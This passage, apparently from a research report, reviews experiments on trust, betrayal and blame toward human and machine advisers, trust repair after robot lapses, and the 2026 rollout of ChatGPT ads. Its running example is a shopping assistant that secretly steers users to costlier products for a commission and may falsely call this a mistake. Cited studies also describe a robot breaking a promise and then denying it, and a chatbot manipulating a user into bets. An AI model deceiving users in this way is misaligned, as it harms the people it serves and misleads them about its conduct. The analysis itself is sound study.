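As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose a jar contains $20. An adviser with a secret conflict of interest suggests $24, and the client subtracts $2 out of ordinary caution, for an estimate of $22. Another adviser discloses the conflict and suggests $28, and the client subtracts $4, for an estimate of $24. She discounted the second adviser's suggestion by twice as much, but her error still rose from $2 to $4.

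Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers might do this because they expect clients to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, or because they feel less guilty about biased advice once they have given fair warning. The client knows that the advice is biased but not by how much. These advisers had no reputation to protect, however, and the clients could not look up the right answer. A warning should be more useful to someone who can easily compare prices elsewhere.

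Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could look like accusing the adviser of bias, or like declining to help the adviser earn a commission. The pressure weakened when a third party made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. The principals in the Cornell trust games may have felt similarly uncomfortable showing distrust.

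Disclosure helps more when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, which let them truthfully tell their clients that they had no conflict, and the clients received less biased advice. A disclosure rule would do less for customers of a business that depends on commissions, because the business cannot turn them down without losing most of its income.

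## Whether people feel betrayed by machines, 2018 to 2026

The advisers in the disclosure experiments were people, so they could feel guilty about misleading a client, and clients could worry about offending them. An AI assistant can give equally biased advice, but many users assume that it has no feelings and wants nothing for itself. If betrayal hurts because someone chose to put their own interest first, a machine may be unable to cause that hurt.

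However, experiments since the 1990s have found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers have no intentions. The air-bag studies also suggest that a product can make people feel something like betrayal.

### The same advice from a person and a program

*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's willingness to rely on a human financial adviser and on an algorithm. Kormylo's doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes the experiments more fully. Kormylo predicted that a risk of betrayal would put people off both advisers, but that the effect would be stronger for the human one.

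The main experiment had 275 participants, who signed up online and joined a video call. Each received points worth $5 to invest in a risky asset over 40 rounds. The market was either good or bad, with a 35% chance of switching after each round. In every round, participants could choose how much to invest or leave the decision to an adviser.

Some participants had Brandon as their adviser, an MBA student who appeared on the call in professional clothes. The others had an algorithm, which they saw only as a graphic on a waiting page. The same formula produced the advice in both cases, and Brandon merely submitted it. In a pilot, the formula earned 65% more than people who invested for themselves, and the participants knew that those who used the adviser earned more on average.

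After ten rounds, some participants read a warning about the adviser's incentives. In one version, Brandon's pay depended on how often he invested, and he would occasionally over-invest on purpose when he wasn't confident that the market was good. The other version described the algorithm in almost the same words, as "designed to earn revenue" based on how often it invested. A second group read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors, and a third received no warning. The incentive and error warnings both mentioned an increased risk and attributed a small share of past losses to the problem.

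The table shows how often participants used the adviser. It includes a second experiment with 123 students, whose figures come from the regression estimates.

| | No warning | Warning of error | Warning of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants, human adviser | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Online participants, algorithm | 41% | 49% | 46% |
| Students, human adviser | 42% | – | 30% |
| Students, algorithm | 31% | – | 38% |

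The self-interest warning cut use of Brandon by 16 percentage points, or about a third, while the error warning made no difference. Neither warning significantly changed use of the algorithm. The effect of the self-interest warning differed by about 21 points between the two advisers, a statistically significant difference. After Kormylo adjusted for participants' gender, education, investing experience and similar characteristics, the difference fell to 18 points and was no longer significant at the usual level.

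The student experiment used a different human adviser and ran through a laboratory that forbids deceiving participants. The drop in use of the human adviser was smaller, at 12 points, and not quite significant. But the self-interest warning again affected the two advisers clearly differently, and it switched students' preference from the person to the algorithm.

Avoiding Brandon cost participants money because his advice was better than most participants' own decisions. Participants who had Brandon and read no warning earned $10.29, and those who read the self-interest warning earned $2.15 less. Kormylo and colleagues also report a loss of about 20% in the published version. However, participants who read about Brandon's errors earned $1.50 less even though they used him as often as those who read no warning, so luck may explain some of the $2.15.

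At the end, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would feel betrayed if they used the adviser and lost money. The self-interest warning raised the average from 2.7 to 3.6 for Brandon. For the algorithm, the average was 3.1 without the warning and 2.8 with it. People who had the algorithm did not entirely reject the idea of feeling betrayed, but learning about its incentives did not make them expect to feel more betrayed.

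Use of the algorithm dipped just after the self-interest warning and recovered within ten rounds. Kormylo takes this as a sign of betrayal aversion that soon wore off. But the warning's estimated effect over those ten rounds was less than one point, so the dip could easily be ordinary variation.

The experiment gives good evidence that people react differently to a self-interested person and a self-interested program, but it is less clear that betrayal aversion is the reason. The warnings did not give exact odds, so participants may have read more into one than the other. They may have thought that a person who over-invests for money might do other things for money too, but that the algorithm had only the fixed fault described in the warning. Participants who thought this would avoid Brandon because they expected worse advice from him. The size of the drop makes this explanation more plausible,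 since trust games suggest that most people ask for only slightly better odds from a person than from chance.

Brandon also had a face and a name, unlike the algorithm. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments in which people relied on financial advice mainly because they felt the adviser cared about their financial well-being. Confidence in the adviser's ability to analyse data mattered less. A chatbot that remembers a shopper's budget and asks how she liked her last pair of headphones may make her feel somewhat cared for, which a graphic on a waiting page is unlikely to do. If so, people's reactions to a disloyal chatbot may fall between their reactions to Brandon and to the algorithm.

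### Machines in trust games

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) dealt more carefully with what people expect in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*. In their trust game, the second player was either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did. The researchers confirmed that replacing the person with the machine did not change participants' beliefs about how others would behave or their attitudes to ambiguity. Participants still trusted the person less than the machine. Ambiguity attitudes influenced trust but did not explain this difference.

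Facial-expression software also detected more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding whether to trust. Nobody had betrayed them yet, so this would be anger at the prospect of betrayal rather than at a loss. That is consistent with emotion causing the reluctance to trust, though people also frown when they concentrate.

The machine in this game had no goal. It copied the frequency of human choices, which makes it similar to the random draw in the risky dictator game. The study is therefore better evidence that people dislike being betrayed by other people than that they would forgive a machine with a goal.

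In an earlier experiment, the money a machine kept sometimes went to a person. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, ran three versions of a trust game with 387 people, mostly students. In each, an investor could send any part of $10 to a partner, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. In the first version, the partner was a person who decided how much to return. In the second, it was a virtual "robot" that chose its return at random from the amounts people had returned after receiving the same sum. The third used the same robot, but any money it kept went to another participant, who made no decisions.

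Afterwards, participants rated their emotions. The last three rows of the table show how strongly an emotion was related to what happened in the game, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| | Person | Robot alone | Robot with a beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount invested | $6.01 | $6.11 | $6.18 |
| Larger loss, more anger | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Larger gain, more gratitude | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
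| Smaller investment, more guilt | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Investors trusted all three partners about equally. Comparing the first and third versions is especially useful because a human gained from the investor's trust in both, much as in the original trust game and risky dictator game. If investors were averse to betrayal, they should have sent less to a person than to the robot with a beneficiary. They sent 17 cents less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with about 80 investors in each version, the experiment could have missed a real difference of as much as a dollar.

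Emotions depended more on the partner. Investors who lost money to a person were angrier the more they lost, and this relationship was significantly weaker with robots. Schniter and colleagues did not find such a clear difference for frustration, which people can feel about any disappointing result. However, the losses were only a few dollars, and average anger was low in all three versions, between 1.5 and 1.8 on a five-point scale.

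Investors seem to have had the beneficiary in mind, since they felt guiltier about sending little when a person stood to gain, but not when the robot was alone. The link between losses and anger was also stronger when the robot had a beneficiary (0.42) than when it was alone (0.28). This could mean that people resent a machine more when somebody profits from its selfishness, but the groups were too small to show this reliably.

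The beneficiary had not programmed the robot or hidden anything from the investor, and Schniter and colleagues expected investors not to hold her responsible. A company that secretly sets an assistant to favour sellers who pay gives users much more reason to be angry.

### Expecting an AI to be selfish

People can also distrust a machine without fearing betrayal. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people played two-player games for real money. ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still received the winnings.

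People played five games, including a trust game, an ultimatum game and a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, each player either hunts a stag, which succeeds only if both do, or catches a hare alone for a smaller but certain reward. When people knew ChatGPT was deciding for their partner, they trusted and cooperated less in every game. They expected ChatGPT to be more selfish and less fair than a person, so more of them chose the hare.

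This pessimism was mostly mistaken. ChatGPT tended to cooperate and usually chose what would earn the two players the most in total, so both lost money when the human held back. An exception was a game in which the players had to pick the same item from a list. ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular answer. When people were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as they would with a person.

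These results seem to contradict those of Delle Foglie and colleagues, whose participants trusted the machine more. But that machine copied human behaviour, and participants expected the same from both partners, whereas the players in the larger study formed their own opinions of ChatGPT. People may therefore mind being let down by a machine less but expect it to happen more often.

For example, suppose a principal needs at least a 40% chance of a good outcome to trust a machine, and a betrayal cost of 0.15 raises that threshold to about 48% for a person. If she thinks 55% of people and 35% of machines would treat her fairly, she trusts the person and not the machine, even though only the person could make her feel betrayed.

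Some of the behaviour in these games had causes other than distrust. People offered ChatGPT less money in the ultimatum game, possibly because they thought a program would accept any offer above zero. People may also find a machine less appealing to deal with. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) mentions a truck-sharing platform whose voice chatbot called drivers. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was an AI, the drivers' response rate fell by 11%. They may have expected the conversation to be tedious.

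### An AI that profits and a company that lies

In Banks (2025), *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, 28 people discussed invented conversations between a user and a chatbot. Banks designed one as a betrayal. After years of use, the chatbot answers a question to the user's satisfaction, then reveals that it is also using their whole chat history to improve its own performance and profits.

Six interviewees thought this behaviour was bad, six thought it was good, and fifteen had mixed feelings. Nobody described it as disloyal. Those who objected mainly said the user had not consented or could not tell how the chatbot was using the data. Five of those with mixed feelings said the user should have known better.

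The interviewees were willing to accuse a chatbot of dishonesty in other cases. In another conversation, the chatbot persuaded the user to bet on coin tosses and won three times in a row. Twenty people condemned this as manipulation, trickery or cheating. People can evidently call a chatbot a cheat without thinking that it owes them loyalty.

However, the data conversation is a weak test of betrayal, because the user received a good answer and the chatbot told her what it was doing. The harm would have been more obvious if it had steered her to the $140 headphones to earn a commission. The interviewees were also few and politically unrepresentative, and what people say about an invented conversation may differ from how they would feel if it happened to them.

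People report feeling betrayed when a company misleads them about its use of AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that claimed either to use AI or not to. In the scenario, they later fell ill and the policy covered less than they had expected. They then learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate their coverage.

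Participants rated how much they felt cheated, betrayed and lied to, and whether the company had meant to take advantage of or abuse them. The table shows the average rating on a seven-point scale.

| | Company told the truth | Company lied |
|---|---|---|
| It used AI | 5.06 | 5.51 |
| It did not use AI | 4.37 | 5.20 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that people feel betrayed when a company falsely denies using AI, but not when it falsely claims to use it. Among companies that denied using AI, those that lied scored 1.14 points higher on betrayal than those that told the truth. Among companies that claimed to use it, the difference was only 0.14. But the companies in each comparison differed in whether they used AI as well as in whether they lied.

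Comparing companies that did the same thing is more informative. Among companies that used AI, lying about it raised the betrayal score by 0.45 points. Lying raised the score by 0.83 points among those that did not use AI, so both kinds of lie seem to matter. An honest company's betrayal score was also 0.69 points higher if it used AI than if it did not, so part of the apparent reaction to concealment may be a dislike of letting AI decide on medical coverage.

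All participants had a grievance because the policy covered less than they had hoped, which may explain why the score was above the midpoint even when the company was honest and did not use AI. They were only slightly less willing to renew when the company had hidden its AI (1.95 out of seven) than when it had disclosed it (2.04). Most had little wish to renew in either case, so the extra sense of betrayal could do little to lower their willingness further.

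The questions were about the company rather than the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone felt betrayed by the AI itself. It does suggest that people readily feel betrayed in a situation involving a machine when they can see a company behind it.

### Who gets the blame

A user who doesn't blame the program may blame its provider instead. Or she may blame nobody very much, because the provider can say it didn't know what the program would do.

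When Banks asked 28 interviewees about bad behaviour by AI, 17 brought up people's misuse of it, and one said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". In the coin-toss conversation, some blamed programmers who wanted money. Interviewees blamed users and programmers least in a conversation where the chatbot gave absurd advice about writing a paper, which many saw as a malfunction. People may blame a machine for its errors and its makers for its greed, although the interviews were not designed to test this.

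People can also blame one party more without blaming another less. Banks cites earlier research in which people who thought an AI had done intentional harm blamed both the AI and its developer. A shopper could similarly call the assistant a cheat and still want the authorities to fine the company.

Researchers disagree about how much people blame the machine itself. According to Banks, people generally blame AI agents more than humans for similar behaviour. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes mixed findings. In some studies, people held machines and humans responsible to similar degrees. In others, they blamed humans more for immoral decisions, or felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The studies covered very different cases, from car accidents to hiring, so there may be no general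 answer.

Leib and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Some of these people had received advice from an AI or another person to be selfish or generous. Participants punished selfishness less if the advice had encouraged it, and more if it had encouraged generosity.

Participants held selfish people more responsible when those people had followed advice from an AI rather than from a person, so participants seem to have assigned less of the responsibility to the AI than to a human adviser. But participants punished both groups about equally, so a difference in how people assign responsibility may not change what they will pay to punish. This is only indirect evidence about AI providers, because the people in the experiment had no part in designing the AI that advised them.

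Other evidence suggests that machines can shield the people who use them from blame. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which participants judged people who had delegated a task that then went badly. Participants were more lenient when the task had gone to a machine than when it had gone to a person. This leniency might not extend to a provider that profited from the poor result, especially if the provider had kept the arrangement secret.

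A provider could also make its intentions harder to prove. In another study that Irlenbusch describes, by Köbis and colleagues, people who delegated a task to an AI were more likely to seek dishonest results when they could set a goal for the AI or choose its training data than when they had to state explicit rules. Similarly, a company that tells its assistant to raise sales revenue can deny having told it to hide the $100 headphones. Some users may accept that excuse. But players in the trembling-hand game punished accidents that the other player could partly control, and a provider has a good deal of control over its assistant.

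None of the experiments with machines closely matches the hidden commission. The table shows who gains in each case and who is responsible for what the machine does.

| Machine | Who gains at the person's expense | Who determines its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in the investment game | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Robot with a beneficiary | A participant who makes no decisions | The experimenters |
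| ChatGPT in the two-player games | The player it decides for | Its developer, though players could sometimes choose whether to use it |
| Chatbot that uses the chat history | The chatbot, by its own account | Nobody named |
| AI at the health insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| Shopping assistant with a hidden commission | The provider | The provider |

The insurer is the closest match because it both benefits from the low coverage and decides to use AI. Its customers reported strong feelings of betrayal, but they were imagining the situation, and there was no human-run version of the scheme for comparison. The investment game has real money and a human comparison, but it doesn't specify who receives the algorithm's revenue, so it doesn't show that users won't mind when an assistant serves a hidden company.

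Adding one condition to the investment game would help settle the matter. Some participants could read that the company running the algorithm earns a commission on each trade and has set the algorithm to over-invest for that reason. If they avoided the algorithm as much as others avoided Brandon, the apparent lack of betrayal aversion toward it would be due to the original game not mentioning a company. The original groups had about 45 people each, but groups of about 70 would have a good chance of detecting a 16-point drop.

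Whether people feel betrayed by machines may have little effect on whether the headphone shopper asks the assistant for help. Even if a hidden commission feels as bad as betrayal by a stranger in a trust game, that adds only about 60 cents to her expected loss. She is also unlikely to think about the assistant's provider while chatting about headphones, but she could blame the provider if a news story later named it and explained how it earned money from her purchase.

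## How trust in a machine falls and recovers after a lapse, 2015 to 2026

The headphone shopper may drop the assistant after a bad recommendation even if she thinks of it as a tool that cannot betray her. The best-known experiments on machine lapses concern errors of this kind, made by algorithms that had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied it in *Algorithm Aversion*, in five experiments with more than 2,300 participants. In three experiments, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks with the same data.

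In four of the experiments, some participants first saw practice forecasts by the model, a person or both, along with the correct answers, while others saw none. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. The person was usually the participant, but in the last experiment it was someone else.

People made larger errors than the model in every experiment, by 15–29% in forecasts about students and by nearly 100% in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments, this clearly held even for those who had just seen the model outperform the person. Seeing the person's errors did not significantly reduce the share of participants who chose the person.

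Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own errors. In the last experiment, where the human forecaster was another person, seeing errors lowered confidence in both, from 3.11 to 2.79 for the person and from 3.30 to 2.86 for the model. Some of the original asymmetry may therefore come from people's reluctance to doubt themselves. A shopper choosing between an assistant and a salesperson is more like the participants in the last experiment.

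Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable, since its predictions for the students were wrong by about 23 percentiles on average and participants may have expected better. Their costly mistake was failing to rate the model above the person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were about equally confident in both forecasters, but most still chose the person. In the first experiment, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

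Later research shows that people don't avoid algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, though it cites earlier studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 study, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, so some of what looks like distrust may be a wish to stay in control. Irlenbusch describes research by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than the participants themselves.

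How obvious an error is also affects trust. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared mistakes that a layperson can confidently recognise with equally large ones that are harder to spot. The obvious mistakes did more to put people off a forecasting model and a large language model that helped with reasoning problems, and the effect was much the same when another person made them. Recommending $140 headphones is not an obvious mistake until the shopper sees the equally good pair for $100, so the assistant could make it many times without losing her trust.

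People may also judge algorithms more leniently as algorithms become more familiar. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants. People judged an algorithm's error more harshly than the same error by a person, but the difference shrank when the researchers described the algorithm as the conventional choice.

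In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analysed field data on 221,000 decisions about insulin doses and found the opposite of the 2015 result. Patients increased their use of a dosing algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes. In a laboratory experiment, the asymmetry favoured people when participants made a single decision, as in the 2015 study, and favoured algorithms when they decided repeatedly. Most people use an assistant repeatedly, so the insulin patients are probably the better guide to how they react to ordinary errors.

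### The same lapse by a robot and a person

When an algorithm misjudges a student's prospects, the error is at worst a competence violation. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) compared such violations with selfish behaviour and broken promises in a trust game called Checkmate. Each participant started with $50 and could lend a partner $1 to $13 in each of five rounds. The partner used the loan to earn money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze, then decided how much to send back. Some participants had a human partner in another room, and others had a small humanoid robot on the desk beside them. The partner's runs through the maze were actually recordings.

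In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down in one of three ways. It ran into buildings and missed boxes, sent back less than it had promised, or mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share. The participant received the same amount in every case. Collecting red boxes comes closest to taking a hidden commission, because the partner works competently but for its own gain.

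Participants rated the partner's ability lowest when it performed badly. Their ratings of its integrity and its concern for them fell by similar amounts after either kind of lapse. They seem to have doubted a clumsy partner's character too, just as viewers doubted the character of an accountant when they heard that the accountant didn't know the tax rules. The ratings partly recovered after the partner behaved well in the final round.

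The ratings did not differ significantly between the robot and the human partner. Participants lent less after the lapses, but they cut their loans to the person more than those to the robot. They made their last loan before the partner made amends, so the experiment cannot show whether lending would have recovered.

The study had only 44 participants across six versions of the game, or about seven per version, and Alarcon and colleagues say the sample was too small. Also, the robot moved and talked in the same room as the participant, while the human partner was out of sight. Participants may also have wondered what a robot would do with the money it kept.

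*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an error with a deliberate decision. In the study, 44 students played two missions in a military computer game, following a guide who was supposed to steer them around explosives. The guide was a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each mission, an explosion went off just ahead of the student but did no harm.

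The guide then explained what had happened. In one mission, it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and admitted that this had put the student in danger. Students rated the guide before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

The table shows these ratings on a five-point scale, averaged over both kinds of guide. The last column gives the rise after the explanation as a share of the fall after the explosion. For example, integrity fell 0.9 points and then rose 0.8 when the guide blamed its sensor, regaining 89% of the loss. The shares are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

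| | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Error: concern for the student | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 89% |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 22% |
| Choice: concern for the student | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | None (fell further) |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

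The robot's perceived integrity recovered 89% of its loss after an error and none after a choice. The soldier's recovered 89% and 22%, but whether the guide was a robot or a soldier made no significant difference. By the same measure, the accountant in the study by Kim and colleagues recovered all her lost integrity when she apologised for ignorance, but only 20% when she apologised for dishonesty.

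Kox and colleagues had expected students to judge the robot more harshly for errors and the soldier more harshly for choices. They cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. These students judged both guides by their intentions. That may be because both were on-screen characters who could speak but not listen, which made the soldier seem less human than he would have in person.

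The wording may account for some of the difference between the explanations. When the guide blamed the sensor, it said "I failed to advise you correctly", which sounds like an apology, but it never said it had been wrong to choose the quick route. Students also had little time to reconsider and gave their last ratings before learning whether the guide's next instruction was any good, so the recovery shows how far words alone can restore a machine's reputation within a few minutes.

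A better reputation may not lead to more use. Students were asked whether they would take the guide on another mission. The robot scored 3.2 out of five when its lapse was explained as an error and 2.5 when it was explained as a choice, while the soldier scored 2.8 and 2.5. Neither the explanation nor the type of guide had a significant effect, although a sample of 44 could easily miss a moderate one.

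### Learning more slowly from an AI's failures

Longer games can show how trust changes as people gain experience. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, labelled human or AI. Each partner had a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% chance of returning money in any round, and participants had to learn these odds from the results.

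Participants were about equally willing to invest in human and AI partners at the start. As the game went on, they invested more often in the AI partners and were less likely to stop investing in them after losing money. With human partners, investment fell faster when the chance of a return was lower, but with AI partners that chance had no significant effect on how investment changed over time.

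Tan and colleagues explained this behaviour with a reinforcement learning model, which assumes that people keep a running estimate of what a partner is worth and adjust it after each round. In its basic form, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate, *α*, determines how far one result moves the estimate. If it is zero, the person learns nothing, and if it is one, she considers only the latest round. The researchers estimated separate rates for good and bad results. The rate for bad results was lower with AI partners than with human partners, but the rate for good results did not differ significantly between them.

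Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 0.60 for both partners, and a failure to return money counts as zero. With a learning rate of 0.30 for the person, one failure lowers her estimate to 0.42 and a second to 0.29. With a rate of 0.15 for the AI, two failures lower her estimate only to 0.43. If she stops investing when her estimate falls below 0.30, she stops after two failures in a row by the person, but only after five by the AI.

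In the model, choices about AI partners also followed the estimates less closely. Tan and colleagues interpret this as exploration, but participants may have just been less attentive. Random choices could explain why people kept investing in an AI that rarely paid, but they can't easily explain why people also invested more in an AI that usually paid, since randomness should have made them miss good opportunities.

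This result agrees with the larger loans to the robot in Checkmate and with the insulin data. Together, they suggest that people who use a machine repeatedly are fairly tolerant of its failures. That tolerance is useful when the failures are random, since even a good adviser will sometimes be wrong, but harmful when the machine is consistently biased, because the user will take longer to notice the bias.

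The AI partners in this game gave no reason for keeping the money. Participants might have reacted very differently to a message revealing that the AI had a conflict of interest. They also saw the result of every investment immediately, whereas the headphone shopper may never find out about the cheaper pair. If she doesn't, she will have no failures to learn from, and a single news story might change her opinion more than years of use.

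Experience with one partner can also affect trust in others. In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, people played 50 rounds with partners described as human or AI. Over time, they invested more in trustworthy partners and less in untrustworthy ones, even when they met a new partner in every round. A user who catches one assistant favouring sellers may therefore become warier of other assistants, much as Madoff's fraud led clients to leave honest advisers.

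### When a robot apologises or denies it

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot played ten rounds of a shooting game against each of 82 participants. Before the third round, it promised not to use a bonus to freeze the participant's spaceship, then used it anyway. With some participants, it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the lapse look like incompetence. With others, it cheered. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

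In the next round, participants received a bonus of their own, which they could use to freeze the robot or to destroy asteroids for points. The table shows how many froze the robot.

| | Robot apologised | Robot denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot said it hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Robot cheered | 30% | 60% |

Participants earned about 58 points on average when they chose to freeze the robot and 90 when they chose the asteroids, though freezing the robot also stopped it from scoring for 15 seconds. Many of those who froze the robot mentioned retaliation when they explained their choices. People will evidently give up points to retaliate against a machine, at least one that has a body, talks and gloats.

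The desire to retaliate soon faded. Participants had two more chances to freeze the robot, and the published averages imply that about 19% of those who had seen it cheer froze it each time, compared with 21% of those who had heard it blame the wrong button. They may still not have trusted it. After the game, participants who had received an apology rated the robot's trustworthiness at 2.88 out of seven if it had cheered and 3.54 if it had blamed the button. Nobody rated it before the broken promise, so the share of trust that recovered cannot be calculated.

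Denial worked less well for this robot than for the accountant accused of dishonesty. Among participants who had seen the robot cheer, twice as many retaliated after a denial as after an apology, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Viewers could believe the accountant's denial because they had heard only an allegation, whereas the robot's participants had watched it break its promise. Even so, they rated the robot slightly more trustworthy after a denial than after an apology, a difference that could easily be chance. After a denial, they also agreed less strongly that it had lied to them, perhaps because the robot admitted breaking its promise when it apologized.

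Research on how robots can repair trust has produced mixed results (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025). According to Kox and colleagues, some studies found that denial works better for integrity violations and apology for competence violations, while others found the reverse. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation by a robot, and found that denial made people more uncomfortable than either alternative after both kinds of violation. One reason for the mixed results may be that people distinguish less clearly between competence and integrity when a robot is at fault than when a person is, as Zhang (2021) found in an online experiment.

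In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2021), trust in an artificial teammate recovered significantly only if its apology expressed regret, and it recovered more if the teammate also explained what had gone wrong. An explanation alone may not be enough, as Kox and colleagues note that robots' explanations did not consistently repair trust in work by Esterwood and Robert.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) tested whether agents that gave investment advice regained more trust by blaming themselves or an outside cause. A human-like agent regained more trust when it took the blame, and a machine-like agent when it blamed an outside cause. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), a small study with 37 participants, people thought voice assistants recovered better from errors when the assistants sincerely accepted the blame.

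These findings are hard to apply to a hidden commission. If the shopping assistant says "I'm sorry, I made a mistake", it takes the blame but wrongly describes a deliberate arrangement as an error. If it says its provider told it to favour the expensive pair, it blames an outside cause, but the shopper may then trust the provider even less. The provider has a reason to prefer the first answer, because the guide in the military game regained far more trust by reporting a weak sensor than by admitting a choice.

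Very few experiments involve a machine that served a third party. The runner in Checkmate kept the money for itself, the robot in the shooting game played to win, and the guide put speed ahead of safety on a mission it shared with the student. Kox and colleagues report that most earlier studies of violations other than poor performance similarly used robots that acted selfishly, pursued money or broke promises to cooperate. In the study by Schniter and colleagues, one robot did earn money for someone else, but nobody tried to repair the investors' trust afterwards.

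Experiments on trust repair by language-model assistants are also scarce. The language model that Müller-Trede and colleagues tested made reasoning mistakes and had no conflict of interest. The closest available estimate therefore comes from the military game, where explaining a deliberate choice restored roughly 10% of the perceived integrity the machine had lost. A shopping assistant might regain even less, because the guide in the game could say that speed helped the mission, while a commission does nothing for the shopper.

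## AI assistants paid by advertisers and vendors, 2024 to 2026

Most machines in the trust-repair experiments acted for themselves, but companies now pay to reach users through several real assistants. Microsoft was showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot by 2023. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat histories to personalise advertisements. Google added advertisements to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) dates the desktop launch of these advertisements to May 2025.

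### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States. Only people on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan would see the advertisements, which would be labelled and placed at the bottom of answers. The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. It also said it would put users' trust ahead of revenue.

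OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chose advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user had responded to before. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of clicks. Free users could turn advertisements off if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI did not show advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, and it kept them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

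By 11 August, OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT ads to eight more countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would launch in 31 European countries and repeated the promise about answers. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* gives the starting date as 24 August. Personalised targeting was off at first in the European Economic Area, where data-protection law restricts it. By the end of August, advertisers were spending at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

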